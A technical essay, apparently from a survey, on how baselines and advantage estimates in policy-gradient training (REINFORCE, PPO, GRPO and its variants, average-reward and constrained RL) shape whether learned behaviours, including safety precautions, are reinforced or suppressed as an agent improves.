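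*Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) analyses how the baseline affects the policy that training ends with, when a softmax policy keeps learning from the same old policy's samples. If the baseline is below the old policy's average reward, the new policy does at least as well as the old one and can keep a range of acts. If the baseline reaches that average, the range suddenly shrinks, usually to a single act, which may be the wrong one.

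Suppose training in the three-act example keeps reusing samples from the starting policy, which chose the acts 5%, 25% and 70% of the time and averaged a reward of 0.20. Under their formula, with a baseline of 0.20, the policy ends up choosing only the middle act, because that act has the largest product of frequency and advantage in the old data (0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10, compared with 0.04 for the best act). With a baseline of zero, the policy ends up choosing the best act 25% of the time and the middle one 75% of the time.

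A low baseline is safer when an agent learns from old data. Chung and colleagues' results seem to suggest the opposite, because their agents did better with higher baselines. But old data keeps including acts that the agent has stopped choosing, so a high baseline keeps penalising them, whereas in fresh samples those acts no longer appear and the penalties stop. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) argues that the baseline must generally be as low as the smallest reward to guarantee stable learning from old samples.

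*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) shows that when training includes a KL penalty but no correction for the age of the samples, further training leaves the best policy unchanged only if the baseline equals the best achievable value after subtracting the penalty. It also shows that shifting the baseline by a constant can make the policy more cautious about acts that the data barely cover. The standard correction weights each reply by how much more or less likely the current policy is to write it than the policy that generated it, but for long replies these weights vary too much for the correction to be practical.

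### Evidence from language models

Chung, Mei and their colleagues proved their convergence results for bandits, with some extensions to small tasks that have a finite number of situations. Their experiments also used simple policies that store a separate logit for each act. Arnal and colleagues tested the results for stale samples more directly in deep networks. They fine-tuned Llama 8B and Qwen 3B on reasoning tasks and found support for keeping the baseline below the old policy's average reward.

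*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) reports a failure caused by a low baseline. The researchers sampled mostly bad outputs so that training could suppress them, and used the average reward of those samples as the baseline. Training then made "bad-but-not-the-worst" outputs more likely, because they scored above that low average. A higher baseline helped. An average can also be too high, though only when rewards are graded. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) argues that a few high-reward replies can raise a group's mean so that competent replies are penalised.

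With rewards of 1 and 0, a baseline of 0 makes the model learn only from its successes, and a baseline of 1 only from its failures. Other experiments come close to comparing these two extremes. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that learning only from correct answers quickly reduced entropy, while learning only from wrong answers kept it close to the starting model's. *EAPO* (2026) found the same pattern when it trained Qwen3-8B to answer open-ended questions. But more varied behaviour didn't always mean better reasoning. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that training on only one kind of sample harmed reasoning, and that the benefits reported for learning from failures held only for certain models.

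The loss of entropy resembles the committal behaviour in Chung and colleagues' bandits, but its cause is less certain. If every update used fresh samples and weighted them equally, learning only from successes and learning only from failures would produce the same average update, because their baselines differ by a constant. The difference in entropy must then come from sampling noise, reusing samples, or other parts of the algorithm such as clipping, and these comparisons don't separate their effects.

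## How PPO and GRPO estimate the baseline, and what happens late in training

When a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the value of a prompt is the model's probability of answering it correctly. PPO's critic predicts this probability. GRPO estimates it by sampling several responses and taking the fraction that are correct. As the model gets better at a prompt, both baselines rise towards 1, but the two algorithms differ in which responses get large updates and how often they update the model.

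### PPO's critic becomes nearly flat

In a common setup for language models, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that token. This prediction should change within a response, because a good step raises the chance of success and a mistake lowers it.

In practice, the critic's predictions often don't follow changes in the model's chance of success during a response. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimated the true values by letting the model finish the same partial response many times. In one example, the model wrongly claimed that an equation had only one solution, and its chance of success fell by 0.99, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.04. Across many responses, the critic got the direction of such changes right 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last, compared with about 50% for guessing.

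Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found that critics do learn something during training. They get better at telling successful responses from failed ones, while their predictions vary less and less within a response. Part of the explanation may be that every token in a response has the same training target, the final reward $R$. For a response of $T$ tokens with predictions $v_t$ and average prediction $\bar v$, the critic's squared error splits into two parts:

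$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2$$

The last term penalises any variation within the response. With unlimited data, a flexible critic would still do best by predicting the true value at each token, so the penalty matters only because real critics learn from limited data.

If PPO's critic is flat, predicting nearly the same value throughout a response, PPO behaves much like GRPO and gives a useful warning nearly the same negative advantage as an unrelated mistake later in the response. *Hista and Numca* (2026) reports that PPO's critic estimated value no better than GRPO's group average on responses the critic had not trained on.

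When the advantage uses the full final reward, an inaccurate baseline doesn't bias the average update, so training can still separate the warning from the mistake over enough responses. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) reports experiments in which an ordinary critic beat the group mean on a mixture of reasoning puzzles but did slightly worse on a task of predicting program outputs.

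### Rare successes early, rare failures late

GRPO subtracts the group mean and then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the group is large and the model succeeds with probability $p$. The mean reward is $p$. A success lies $1-p$ above it and a failure lies $p$ below it, so the variance is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

Dividing each distance by the square root of the variance gives the advantages of a success and a failure, which Mroueh (2025) derives in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*:

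$$A_{+} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{-} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

The table compares them with the advantages before the division, which are also what PPO would use if its critic were accurate.

| Success rate | Success, mean subtracted | Failure, mean subtracted | Success, GRPO | Failure, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.9 | −0.1 | +3.00 | −0.33 |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
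| 0.9 | +0.1 | −0.9 | +0.33 | −3.00 |

Early in training, each rare success gets a large update, while the many failures get small ones. This reverses late in training, when failures are rare. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards changes the size of the updates but not the ratio between them. At a success rate of 0.9, the update for a failure is nine times as large as the update for a success with or without the division, which makes both more than three times larger.

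The upward and downward pushes are equal in total. At a success rate of 0.9, nine-tenths of the responses get +0.33 and one-tenth get −3, so each side totals 0.3. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) shows that this total is the standard deviation of the rewards.

The large late penalties might seem to threaten any habit that happens to appear in a failed response. A result by Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, shows why the size of the penalty doesn't settle the matter. They prove that GRPO's update for a group of right and wrong responses is

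$$g = \sigma\,(\bar s_{+} - \bar s_{-})$$

Here $\sigma$ is the group's standard deviation, and $\bar s_{+}$ and $\bar s_{-}$ are the average directions that would make the correct and incorrect responses more likely. Suppose a cautionary sentence appears in 50% of the correct responses and 60% of the incorrect ones. If we treat including it as a single choice, the push on its logit is 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.6) = −0.03 at a success rate of 0.9, and the same at a success rate of 0.1. With right-or-wrong rewards, training discourages a habit if it is more common in incorrect responses than in correct ones. The difference in frequency may change during training, but a rising baseline alone can't reverse the push.

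### Groups in which nothing is learned

If every response in a group gets the same reward, each one equals the group mean and the standard deviation is zero. Implementations then set all the advantages to zero. Bay and Yearick call these groups silent. With right-or-wrong rewards and groups of $G$ responses, the probability of a silent group is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

In a group of eight responses, the chance that all get the same reward is under 1% when the model succeeds half the time, 43% when it succeeds 90% of the time and 92% when it succeeds 99% of the time. GRPO gives every response in such a group zero advantage, so it stops learning from most groups on a prompt that the model has mastered. PPO has no equivalent cut-off. If its critic predicts 0.95 and all the responses succeed, each still gets an advantage of +0.05.

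Silent groups are common even before a model has mastered its training set. Bay and Yearick used Llama-3.1-8B's success rates to calculate how often they would occur on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 math problems. With groups of eight, 44% would be silent. With groups of 64, 17% would still be silent, mostly on problems the model had solved in all or none of its 64 recorded attempts.

When every response in a GRPO group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero, so the rewards neither reinforce nor discourage the model's incidental habits. If the developer uses a KL penalty, it still applies, and on mastered prompts it should slowly pull those habits back towards the starting model's.

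Graded rewards make it rarer for a group to produce no update, because even small differences in score are enough to produce one. GRPO also magnifies those differences. If one response in a group of eight scores lower than seven equal ones, its advantage is −2.65 however small the gap. This matters for helpful behaviours that slightly lower a response's score.

### GRPO, Dr. GRPO and DAPO in a simulation

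Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), a popular variant of GRPO, subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization), another popular variant, keeps the division, discards groups in which every response gets the same reward, and samples more prompts to replace them.

As a group goes from an even split of right and wrong answers to seven right and one wrong, the size of the update falls from 0.50 to 0.33 under GRPO and from 0.25 to 0.11 under Dr. GRPO. GRPO's updates therefore shrink proportionally less than Dr. GRPO's as the model approaches perfect performance. DAPO's updates are the same size as GRPO's, but every prompt in the batch contributes, so late training concentrates on prompts where the model still sometimes fails.

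Bay and Yearick tested these differences in a simulation with 6,000 prompts. Each prompt had its own one-parameter policy, which set the probability of a correct answer. The starting probabilities came from the Big-Math data. Training lasted 150 steps with groups of eight. As the policies improved, the share of silent groups rose towards one and closely followed the formula.

The methods differed most clearly on the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start. The average success rate on these prompts reached 0.99 under GRPO, compared with 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. DAPO was the fastest but had to sample 3.5 times as many responses.

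Some of GRPO's lead over Dr. GRPO may come from taking larger steps. For every mixed group of eight, GRPO's update is two to three times as large, so at the same learning rate it would move faster on every prompt. Prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% made up only a slightly larger share of GRPO's total update (17.0%) than of Dr. GRPO's (14.3%).

The simulation also leaves out most of what could happen to a behaviour in a language model. Its policies share no parameters and their answers can only be right or wrong, so there is no action of intermediate quality that could become more common and then less common. The simulation supports the account of how fast learning slows down on each prompt, but provides no evidence on whether caution or helpfulness survives training.

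### The group mean is biased when it matters

Averaged over all groups, the group mean equals the model's true success rate. But GRPO learns only from groups with both successes and failures, and *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the mean of these groups is biased. On hard prompts, where the model succeeds less than half the time, the mean is too high on average, which makes advantages too low. On easy prompts the bias is reversed, so advantages are too high.

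When a model gets a prompt right 90% of the time, a mixed group of eight answers still contains at least one failure, so its mean can't exceed 7/8, or 0.875. Mixed groups average 0.82. Before dividing by the standard deviation, a wrong answer gets −0.79 on average instead of the −0.9 it would get with the true success rate as the baseline, and a correct answer gets +0.17 instead of +0.1. At a success rate of 10%, the errors reverse, so a correct answer gets +0.79 instead of +0.9 and a wrong one gets −0.17 instead of −0.1. Yang and colleagues conclude that GRPO gives too little credit for solving hard prompts and penalises failures on easy ones too lightly. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the bias.

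Late in training, therefore, the baseline in the groups that count rises more slowly than the policy's value. With graded rewards, this could delay the point at which samples of a middling act start to discourage it. Yang and colleagues extend the result to graded rewards, but can then guarantee the direction of the bias only when the average reward is close to its minimum or maximum.

The bias is less serious than it sounds, at least for a single prompt. A silent group contributes nothing whether the algorithm keeps or discards it. Without division by the standard deviation, leaving these groups out changes the size of the average update but not its direction. But it also changes how much weight each prompt gets relative to the others. Yang and colleagues' remedy adjusts these weights using a running estimate of the model's ability, and it improved results on five mathematics benchmarks.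 This is evidence that the weighting of prompts matters, but the improvement may not come from correcting the bias.

### Adding an imagined perfect response

A developer can also raise the baseline on purpose. *NGRPO* (Nan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this to help models learn from groups in which every answer is wrong. It calculates each group's mean and standard deviation as if the group contained one more response with the maximum reward.

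In a group of eight wrong answers, each answer then gets an advantage of about −0.33 instead of zero. When one of the eight is correct, the correct answer's advantage falls from 2.47 to 1.76, and each wrong answer's advantage falls from −0.35 to −0.50. (These figures use a slightly different standard deviation from the table above.) When seven of the eight are correct, little changes. When all eight are correct, each answer still gets zero advantage, because the imagined response has the same reward as the real ones. NGRPO therefore has most of its effect early in training, or on prompts that stay hard.

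Graded rewards would make NGRPO harsher on middling responses. Suppose all eight responses score 0.5, the highest score the model can reach. GRPO would give each one an advantage of zero, but NGRPO would give each about −0.33, because it compares them with a response that the model can't produce. This is an inference from the formula, since Nan and colleagues tested only mathematics problems with right-or-wrong answers.

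The NGRPO paper reports how often Qwen2.5-Math-7B, after training, solved a problem when allowed between 1 and 256 attempts. On AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, NGRPO had a combined score of 31.3, compared with 28.3 for GRPO and 30.3 for DAPO. Adding only the imagined response raised GRPO's score to 29.6. The full method also learns from all-wrong groups, and it lets a single batch raise the probability of good responses by more than it can lower that of bad ones. Adding more imagined responses reduced the score, which fell to 28.9 with four.

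The proof in the previous section shows that, without the division, the imagined response would change only the size of the average update from fresh samples. Any other effect of the higher baseline must come from the division, sampling noise or the reuse of samples. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) provides some evidence that large shifts in the baseline needn't matter much. In its experiments on science questions, models trained with a constant 0 or 1 in place of the group mean were about as accurate on a single attempt as models trained with ordinary GRPO.

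### Changing the baseline without changing the samples

Most comparisons of group sizes also change how many responses the model generates. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues avoided this in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), where they trained Qwen3-14B to answer factual questions or decline. In both versions, the model wrote eight responses each time it saw a question. One version split them into two groups of four, and the other compared all eight together. Both used a leave-one-out baseline, so each response's baseline came from three other responses in the first version and seven in the second.

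In theory, the difference should be small, because both baselines give the same average update and the larger group only makes the estimate less noisy. For a given prompt, the variance of the advantages should fall by about 14%.

The experiment was too noisy to detect such an effect. On the TriviaQA test questions, the model trained with groups of eight answered 31.0% of questions and got 25.7% of those answers wrong. With groups of four, it answered 27.5% and got 28.7% of those wrong. Terven and colleagues also used a score that rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and gives zero for declining. Groups of eight scored 0.008 higher, but the 99% interval ran from −0.023 to +0.034, and groups of four scored higher in one of the three training runs.

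In *One Offset, Two Directions*, Zhou, Liu and Chen (2026) kept the number of responses fixed, told the model which strategy to use for each one, and moved the baseline towards or away from that strategy's average reward. Both changes brought modest gains, mainly in the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would succeed. Moving the baseline away, which favours responses from the more successful strategies, worked slightly better.

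### One baseline per prompt or one for all

All the group baselines above compare a response with other responses to the same prompt. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs less compute and can work with one response per prompt. It subtracts the average over the whole batch, so easy and hard prompts share a baseline.

Suppose a batch contains equal numbers of responses to an easy prompt and a hard one. On the hard prompt, the model gives a reasonable partial answer worth 0.4 half the time and a useless answer worth 0 the other half. During training it improves on the easy prompt only:

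| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward, easy prompt | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Average reward, hard prompt | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average over both prompts | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Advantage of the partial answer, own prompt's baseline | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Advantage of the partial answer, shared baseline | +0.2 | −0.15 |

With a shared baseline, success on the easy prompt raises the baseline above the partial answer's reward. Training then makes the partial answer less likely each time it is sampled, even though it is still the better of the two answers to the hard prompt.

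As the proof in the previous section implies, the average update still makes the partial answer more likely. With a learning rate of 1, sampling the partial answer late in training lowers its logit by 0.075, but sampling the useless answer raises it by 0.275. The average change is +0.10, the same as with a separate baseline for each prompt. However, keeping the partial answer likely now depends on sampling the useless one, which happens less often as the model improves. A few samples in a row without a useless answer would make the partial answer less likely, and clipping could weaken the large correction when a useless answer does appear.

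*BASIS* (Gong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a shared baseline was from the true values, using a model partway through training on mathematics problems. The errors were largest on easy and hard prompts, because the shared average pulls every estimate towards the middle. The average squared error nearly doubled as the prompts in a batch became more varied.

They also trained Qwen3-4B with 512 responses per step under each method. GRPO with groups of eight averaged 47.1% on seven mathematics benchmarks. With one response per prompt, a shared baseline reached 43.1% and a baseline of zero reached only 19.2%. The comparison with GRPO isn't exact, because groups of eight cover only an eighth as many prompts per step.

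Hu and colleagues argue that comparing responses only within a prompt encourages a model to beat its own other attempts instead of becoming better in general. They trained one model on 30 competition questions. GRPO reached 95% on those questions and 0% on a later year's competition, while their method reached 71% and 2.5%. Their method changed the scaling of the advantages as well as the baseline, so the result doesn't show which change mattered. For complex tasks, however, Hu and colleagues recommend subtracting each prompt's group mean and then dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This keeps success on easy prompts from raising the baseline for a partial answer to a hard one.

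## Acts whose worth depends on what the agent does next

Most of the examples so far had fixed action values. In a longer task, action values change as the agent's later behaviour changes, which gives an act's advantage a second way to reverse. Both ways are visible in the sum of comparisons, now written with action values:

$$A_a = \sum_b p_b\,(Q_a - Q_b)$$

The probabilities $p_b$ change when the agent starts choosing better acts in the same situation. This caused the reversals in the earlier examples, and such reversals need at least three acts. The differences $Q_a - Q_b$ change when the agent behaves differently later on, or when other agents do, and this can cause a reversal with only two acts. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 0.3 now or open a puzzle that gives a reward of 1 if it finds the solution. Opening the puzzle has a negative advantage while the agent solves fewer than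 30% of puzzles and a positive advantage once it solves more than 30%, however often it chooses each act.

An engineer could tell the two causes apart in a training run by recomputing the advantage with the current action probabilities in this situation, but letting an early copy of the policy choose the later actions. If the sign is still reversed, the change in probabilities was enough to reverse it.

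A large rise in value doesn't have to change which acts have a positive advantage. *Direct Advantage Estimation* (Pan, Gürtler and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that repeatedly chooses between "up", which gives a reward of 1, and "down", which gives 0. Neither choice affects what comes next. With ten choices left and a 20% chance of going up each time, going up has an action value of 2.8 and the situation has a value of 2. Once the agent goes up 90% of the time, these become 9.1 and 9. The value has risen by 7, but the advantage of going up has only shrunk from 0.8 to 0.1, because the extra future reward follows either act and cancels out when the value is subtracted from the action value.

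The same paper measured this in a simplified version of the game Breakout. Across 3,072 pairs of situations and acts, advantages changed less from update to update than action values did while PPO trained an agent. The paper describes an exception for a "tree-like" task, where different acts lead to completely different futures. The measurements cover only the size of the changes, not their sign, so they don't show how often advantages reverse.

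An agent's later learning matters most for acts that affect how much of the resulting higher future reward it collects. Two common ways to lose some of that reward are spending time and risking an end to the episode.

### Time costs more as the agent improves

Some tasks have no natural end, such as delivering parcels all day. For these tasks, average-reward reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest reward rate, meaning the average reward per step in the long run. Wan, Naik and Sutton (2021), in *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options*, use an equation for courses of action that last several steps. In the notation used here, it is

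$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R - \bar r L + V(s')\big]$$

where $R$ is the reward collected along the way, $L$ is the number of steps, $\bar r$ is the reward rate and $s'$ is the situation at the end. Values in this setting measure how much better or worse than the average rate the agent will do. Every step costs $\bar r$, because the agent could have spent that step earning its usual reward.

Unlike a baseline, this charge doesn't cancel out of the average update, because $\bar r L$ is larger for acts that take longer.

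A safety check that takes two steps and prevents an expected loss of 1 is worth $1 - 2\bar r$ more than skipping it, where $\bar r$ is the reward rate, provided the agent otherwise ends up in the same situation. This difference is +0.6 at a reward rate of 0.2, zero at 0.5, and −0.6 at 0.8.

The reversal also shows up in the agent's total earnings. Suppose a delivery robot earns 5 per parcel but loses 1 on average to damage unless it checks the load first:

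| | Steps per delivery without the check | Reward rate without the check | Reward rate with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 20 | 4/20 = 0.20 | 5/22 = 0.23 |
| Late in training | 5 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 5/7 = 0.71 |

The check raises the slow robot's reward rate and lowers the fast robot's, so under this reward, training should remove it from the fast robot's behaviour. If the developer still wants the fast robot to check, the penalty for damage is too low, even though the same penalty worked for the slow robot.

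This example follows from the equation, and Wan and colleagues didn't test safety checks, but their experiments do show a reward rate rising during training. In one, an agent repeatedly crossed a grid of four rooms to reach a goal worth 1. The shortest route took 16 steps, so the best possible rate was 1/16. The algorithm's estimate of the rate began at zero, so a two-step detour carried no penalty at first. At the best possible rate, the same detour would carry a penalty of 0.125, an eighth of the goal's reward.

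The algorithm has to estimate the reward rate while it learns, and Wan and colleagues warn that the length of the act multiplies any error in the estimate. If the true rate is 0.8 but the estimate has lagged at 0.4, the safety check appears worth +0.2 instead of −0.6. A lagging critic's errors cancel on average if they are the same for every act, but an underestimated reward rate favours slow acts over fast ones.

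Saha, Deb and colleagues (2026) prove in *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options* that, for small problems, the average squared error in the action values shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of updates. Errors are less predictable with neural networks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (2026) reports that two ways of calculating the same learning signal can give increasingly different results in deep networks, and that using one of them worsens the estimate of the reward rate. An agent could therefore drop a slow precaution well before or after the true crossing point.

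Biologists have used the same cost of time to explain how fast animals act. In *Tonic dopamine* (Niv, Daw and colleagues, 2006), a simulated rat chooses both an action and how long to take over it. Acting faster takes more effort, while acting more slowly forgoes reward equal to the reward rate $\bar r$ times the delay $\tau$. If the effort cost is $C/\tau$ and nothing else depends on the delay, the total cost is smallest at $\tau = \sqrt{C/\bar r}$, so quadrupling the reward rate halves the best delay. Hungry rats in the model even groom faster, because grooming keeps them from pressing the lever for food.

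The model describes well-trained animals and leaves the course of learning to later work. Its proposal that dopamine signals the reward rate is more doubtful. *Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently of Opportunity Cost* (2016) found an effect of dopamine on people's effort that opportunity cost didn't explain. The calculation of how much reward is lost through delay doesn't depend on how the brain represents the reward rate.

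Delay doesn't always lower an agent's total reward. If a language model receives one undiscounted reward at the end of its reply, the delay from adding a sentence of warning doesn't reduce that reward. A fixed penalty per token would lower the total, but by an amount that wouldn't grow as the model improved.

A precaution can also save time. Suppose the check's only benefit is to remove a 20% chance of a breakdown that takes 15 steps to repair. The check takes two steps and saves three on average, so it is worth $3\bar r - 2\bar r = \bar r$. That is +0.2 for the slow robot and +0.8 for the fast one, so checking becomes more valuable as the robot improves.

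### A successful agent has more to lose

When a mistake can end the episode, a rising value can make an agent more cautious. Suppose a risky act pays 1 but has a 0.1 chance of ending the episode, while a safe act pays nothing and lets the agent continue. If continuing is worth $V$, the risky act's action value exceeds the safe one's by

$$1 + 0.9V - V = 1 - 0.1V$$

The risky act is better than the safe one only when $V$, the value of the agent's future, is below 10. It is better by 0.8 for an unskilled agent with $V = 2$ and worse by 2 for a skilled agent with $V = 30$. Training therefore encourages the risky act early and discourages it later, with the opposite effect on the safe act.

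$V$ also depends on whether the agent keeps taking the risk. Suppose the agent faces this choice at every step, earns a steady reward from its ordinary work, and discounts each later step by a factor of 0.99. If the work earns 0.05 per step, always taking the risk is worth about 9.6 in total and never taking it is worth 5. If the work earns 0.20 per step, always taking the risk is worth about 11 and never taking it is worth 20, so getting better at ordinary work is enough to make the agent prefer not to take the risk.

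The loss of future reward deters fatal mistakes only if that reward is positive overall. An agent that expects to lose reward at every further step gains by ending the episode, so early in training it may learn to seek out fatal mistakes. *SoloParkour* (2024), which trained a four-legged robot to cross obstacles, kept rewards from going negative by adding a survival bonus of 0.5 at each step and raising any negative total to zero. Less future reward also remains towards the end of a time-limited episode, so even a skilled agent has little to lose on its last few steps and may take risks there that it avoids earlier.

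Some engineers design the training method so that the penalty for an act grows with the value of the agent's future rewards. In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) trained a four-legged robot with more than 60 constraints, such as limits on the turning force at each joint. When the robot breaks a constraint, the method reduces all its rewards from that step onward by a fraction $\delta$, as if the episode had ended with that probability. With $\delta = 0.05$, a violation reduces the robot's expected total reward by 0.5 if its future rewards are worth 10, and by 2 if they are worth 40.

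In simulation, the resulting robots exceeded a force limit 0.5% of the time and earned a reward of 683, compared with 8% and 593 for a version of PPO that uses penalties. Robots earned nothing when every violation ended all further reward, which suggests that a penalty this severe can stop an agent from learning the task.

These results show that the method works, but not how much of its success comes from the rising value. For most constraints, Chane-Sane and colleagues also raised the maximum $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. The method also compares each violation with the largest recent ones, so a violation of a given size counts for more as the robot's worst violations shrink. Either change would make the robot more cautious even if its value stayed the same.

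### The best act may look bad at first

An unskilled agent may also favour ending the episode, because it can't yet make use of the alternative. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) describes a task in which training suppresses the best act for a very long time before encouraging it.

The task is a chain of situations. In each main situation, the agent can choose from three acts. Two give an immediate reward of about 0.5 and almost always end the episode. The third gives no reward but moves the agent along the chain. In the last situations, the agent chooses between a reward of nearly 1 and a loss of nearly 1, so a skilled agent can get nearly 1 by continuing.

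At the start, the policy picks every act with equal probability, so its expected reward from the end of the chain is about zero. In a main situation near the end, moving on is worth only about 0.25, while stopping is worth 0.5. The three acts have an average value of about 0.42, so moving on has an advantage of about −0.17, even though it will eventually be the best act. Training lowers the logit for moving on until the policy has learned what to do further along the chain, which raises the value of moving on to nearly 1.

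By that time the best act has become rare, and the ordinary softmax gradient changes the logits of rare acts slowly. The agent learns the preceding situation even later, when its best act is rarer still. Li and colleagues prove that the time needed to learn a situation is at least roughly the 1.5th power of the time needed two places further along. Ignoring constants, if one situation takes 1,000 updates, the situation two places earlier takes at least about 32,000, and the one four places earlier at least about 5.6 million.

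With $|\mathcal S|$ situations and a discount factor of $\gamma$, the total number of updates is at least proportional to

$$|\mathcal S|^{\,2^{c/(1-\gamma)}}$$

for some positive constant $c$. This is true even though the algorithm has exact gradients and starts from a uniform policy. With the natural gradient, the number of updates doesn't depend on the number of situations, and it grows only polynomially with $1/(1-\gamma)$.

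By contrast, the logits of the two acts that give an immediate reward rise while the agent is unskilled and fall once it can use the rest of the chain. A single run can therefore discourage one act early and encourage it later, while doing the reverse for others.

Li and colleagues designed the task to be as hard as possible, so their times are a poor guide to typical training. But ordinary precautions can have the same structure. Saving a spare part is useless to a robot that can't yet carry out the repair, and training may make saving rare before the robot learns to repair anything. If so, as the robot gets better at repairs, the advantage of saving turns from negative to positive long before saving becomes common again.

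### Risk-taking when the penalty also changes

In many safety experiments, the size of the penalty is a third quantity that changes during training. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explains why with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fixed fine for each collision. If trips pay enough, the car can earn more by driving recklessly and paying the fines.

This problem gets worse as the car improves, because each step saved is worth more reward. Suppose a reckless shortcut saves five steps but adds a 20% chance of a collision, which carries a fine of 10. The expected fine is 2, while the time saved is worth 1 at a reward rate of 0.2 per step and 4 at a rate of 0.8. The fine needed to make the shortcut break even rises from 5 to 20, in proportion to the reward rate.

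Constrained reinforcement learning sets a limit on harm instead of a fixed fine. The environment reports a separate cost, for instance 1 for each step spent in a dangerous area, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty to keep total cost below the limit. The usual rule for this, as Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) give it in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, is

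$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + K\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of cost, called the multiplier, $J_C$ is the current average cost per episode, $d$ is the limit and $K$ sets how fast the multiplier adjusts. With a limit of 25 and $K = 0.01$, an average cost of 60 raises the multiplier by 0.35. If the average cost then drops to 15, the multiplier falls by 0.1 at each update.

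The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the advantage that the policy then learns from:

$$A(s,a) = A_R(s,a) - \lambda\,A_C(s,a)$$

$A_R$ is the usual reward advantage, and $A_C$ is how much more cost the act leads to than the policy's average. For an act with a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 1, the total is +1 when the multiplier is 1 and −1 when it is 3. Since the multiplier can rise and fall repeatedly, training can switch between encouraging and discouraging the same risky act several times. In a one-step task with fixed rewards and exact updates, an act's advantage could change sign only once, from positive to negative.

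Stooke and colleagues saw this kind of cycling in total costs when they trained simulated robots to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. In most environments, costs overshot the limit or swung above and below it during training, and the multiplier lagged behind. Making the multiplier also respond to the current size of the violation damped these swings.

Stooke and colleagues also note that the pressure towards higher costs can change as the agent learns to earn reward, so the multiplier has to keep adjusting. If all rewards become ten times larger, the correct multiplier does too. They use separate critics for reward and cost because the multiplier can change quickly. A single critic that predicted reward minus penalties would become outdated whenever the multiplier changed, adding another source of lag to the baseline.

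Even with an adjustable penalty, agents can spend much of training above the limit. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) measured how often PPO agents violated their constraint during training under three rules for adjusting the multiplier. The basic rule is the one described above. The PID rule also responds to the current size of the violation and how fast costs are rising. The ADRC rule uses a more elaborate method from control engineering.

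| Task | Basic rule | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 90% | 85% | 50% |
| CarCircle | 47% | 53% | 21% |
| RacecarGoal | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| RacecarPush | 58% | 71% | 47% |

Results varied widely, with standard deviations of 13 to 25 percentage points. ADRC had the lowest average in every task, while PID improved on the basic rule in only two tasks. These differences show that how the penalty adjusts strongly affects how much risk an agent takes during training, even when the task and reward are the same.

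The multiplier doesn't necessarily keep rising as agents improve. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied agents that adapt to a task over successive episodes without changing their weights. On average, the multiplier peaked at 25% to 46% of its maximum and then slowly declined. The peak came within the first three episodes in navigation and speed-control tasks, and around the tenth in a simple search task. The agents may have found ways to earn reward at low cost, so they no longer needed a high penalty.

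Making an agent safer can also greatly reduce its reward. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) compared algorithms on 18 simulated tasks, with three training runs each and a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. PPO with a multiplier reduced the excess over the limit to 2.6% of ordinary PPO's, but it earned only 24% as much reward, and almost no reward on the tasks with a four-legged robot. Unsafe steps didn't end the episode, so ordinary PPO didn't preserve any future reward by avoiding them.

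Ray and colleagues also measured average cost over all of training, which was about a quarter of ordinary PPO's. They point out that a run with large swings can have the same average as a steady one. Total costs also combine all the agent's acts, so they can rise because a particular risk has become more attractive or because a faster robot passes more hazards. These totals therefore cannot isolate the effect of a rising value on a single risky act.

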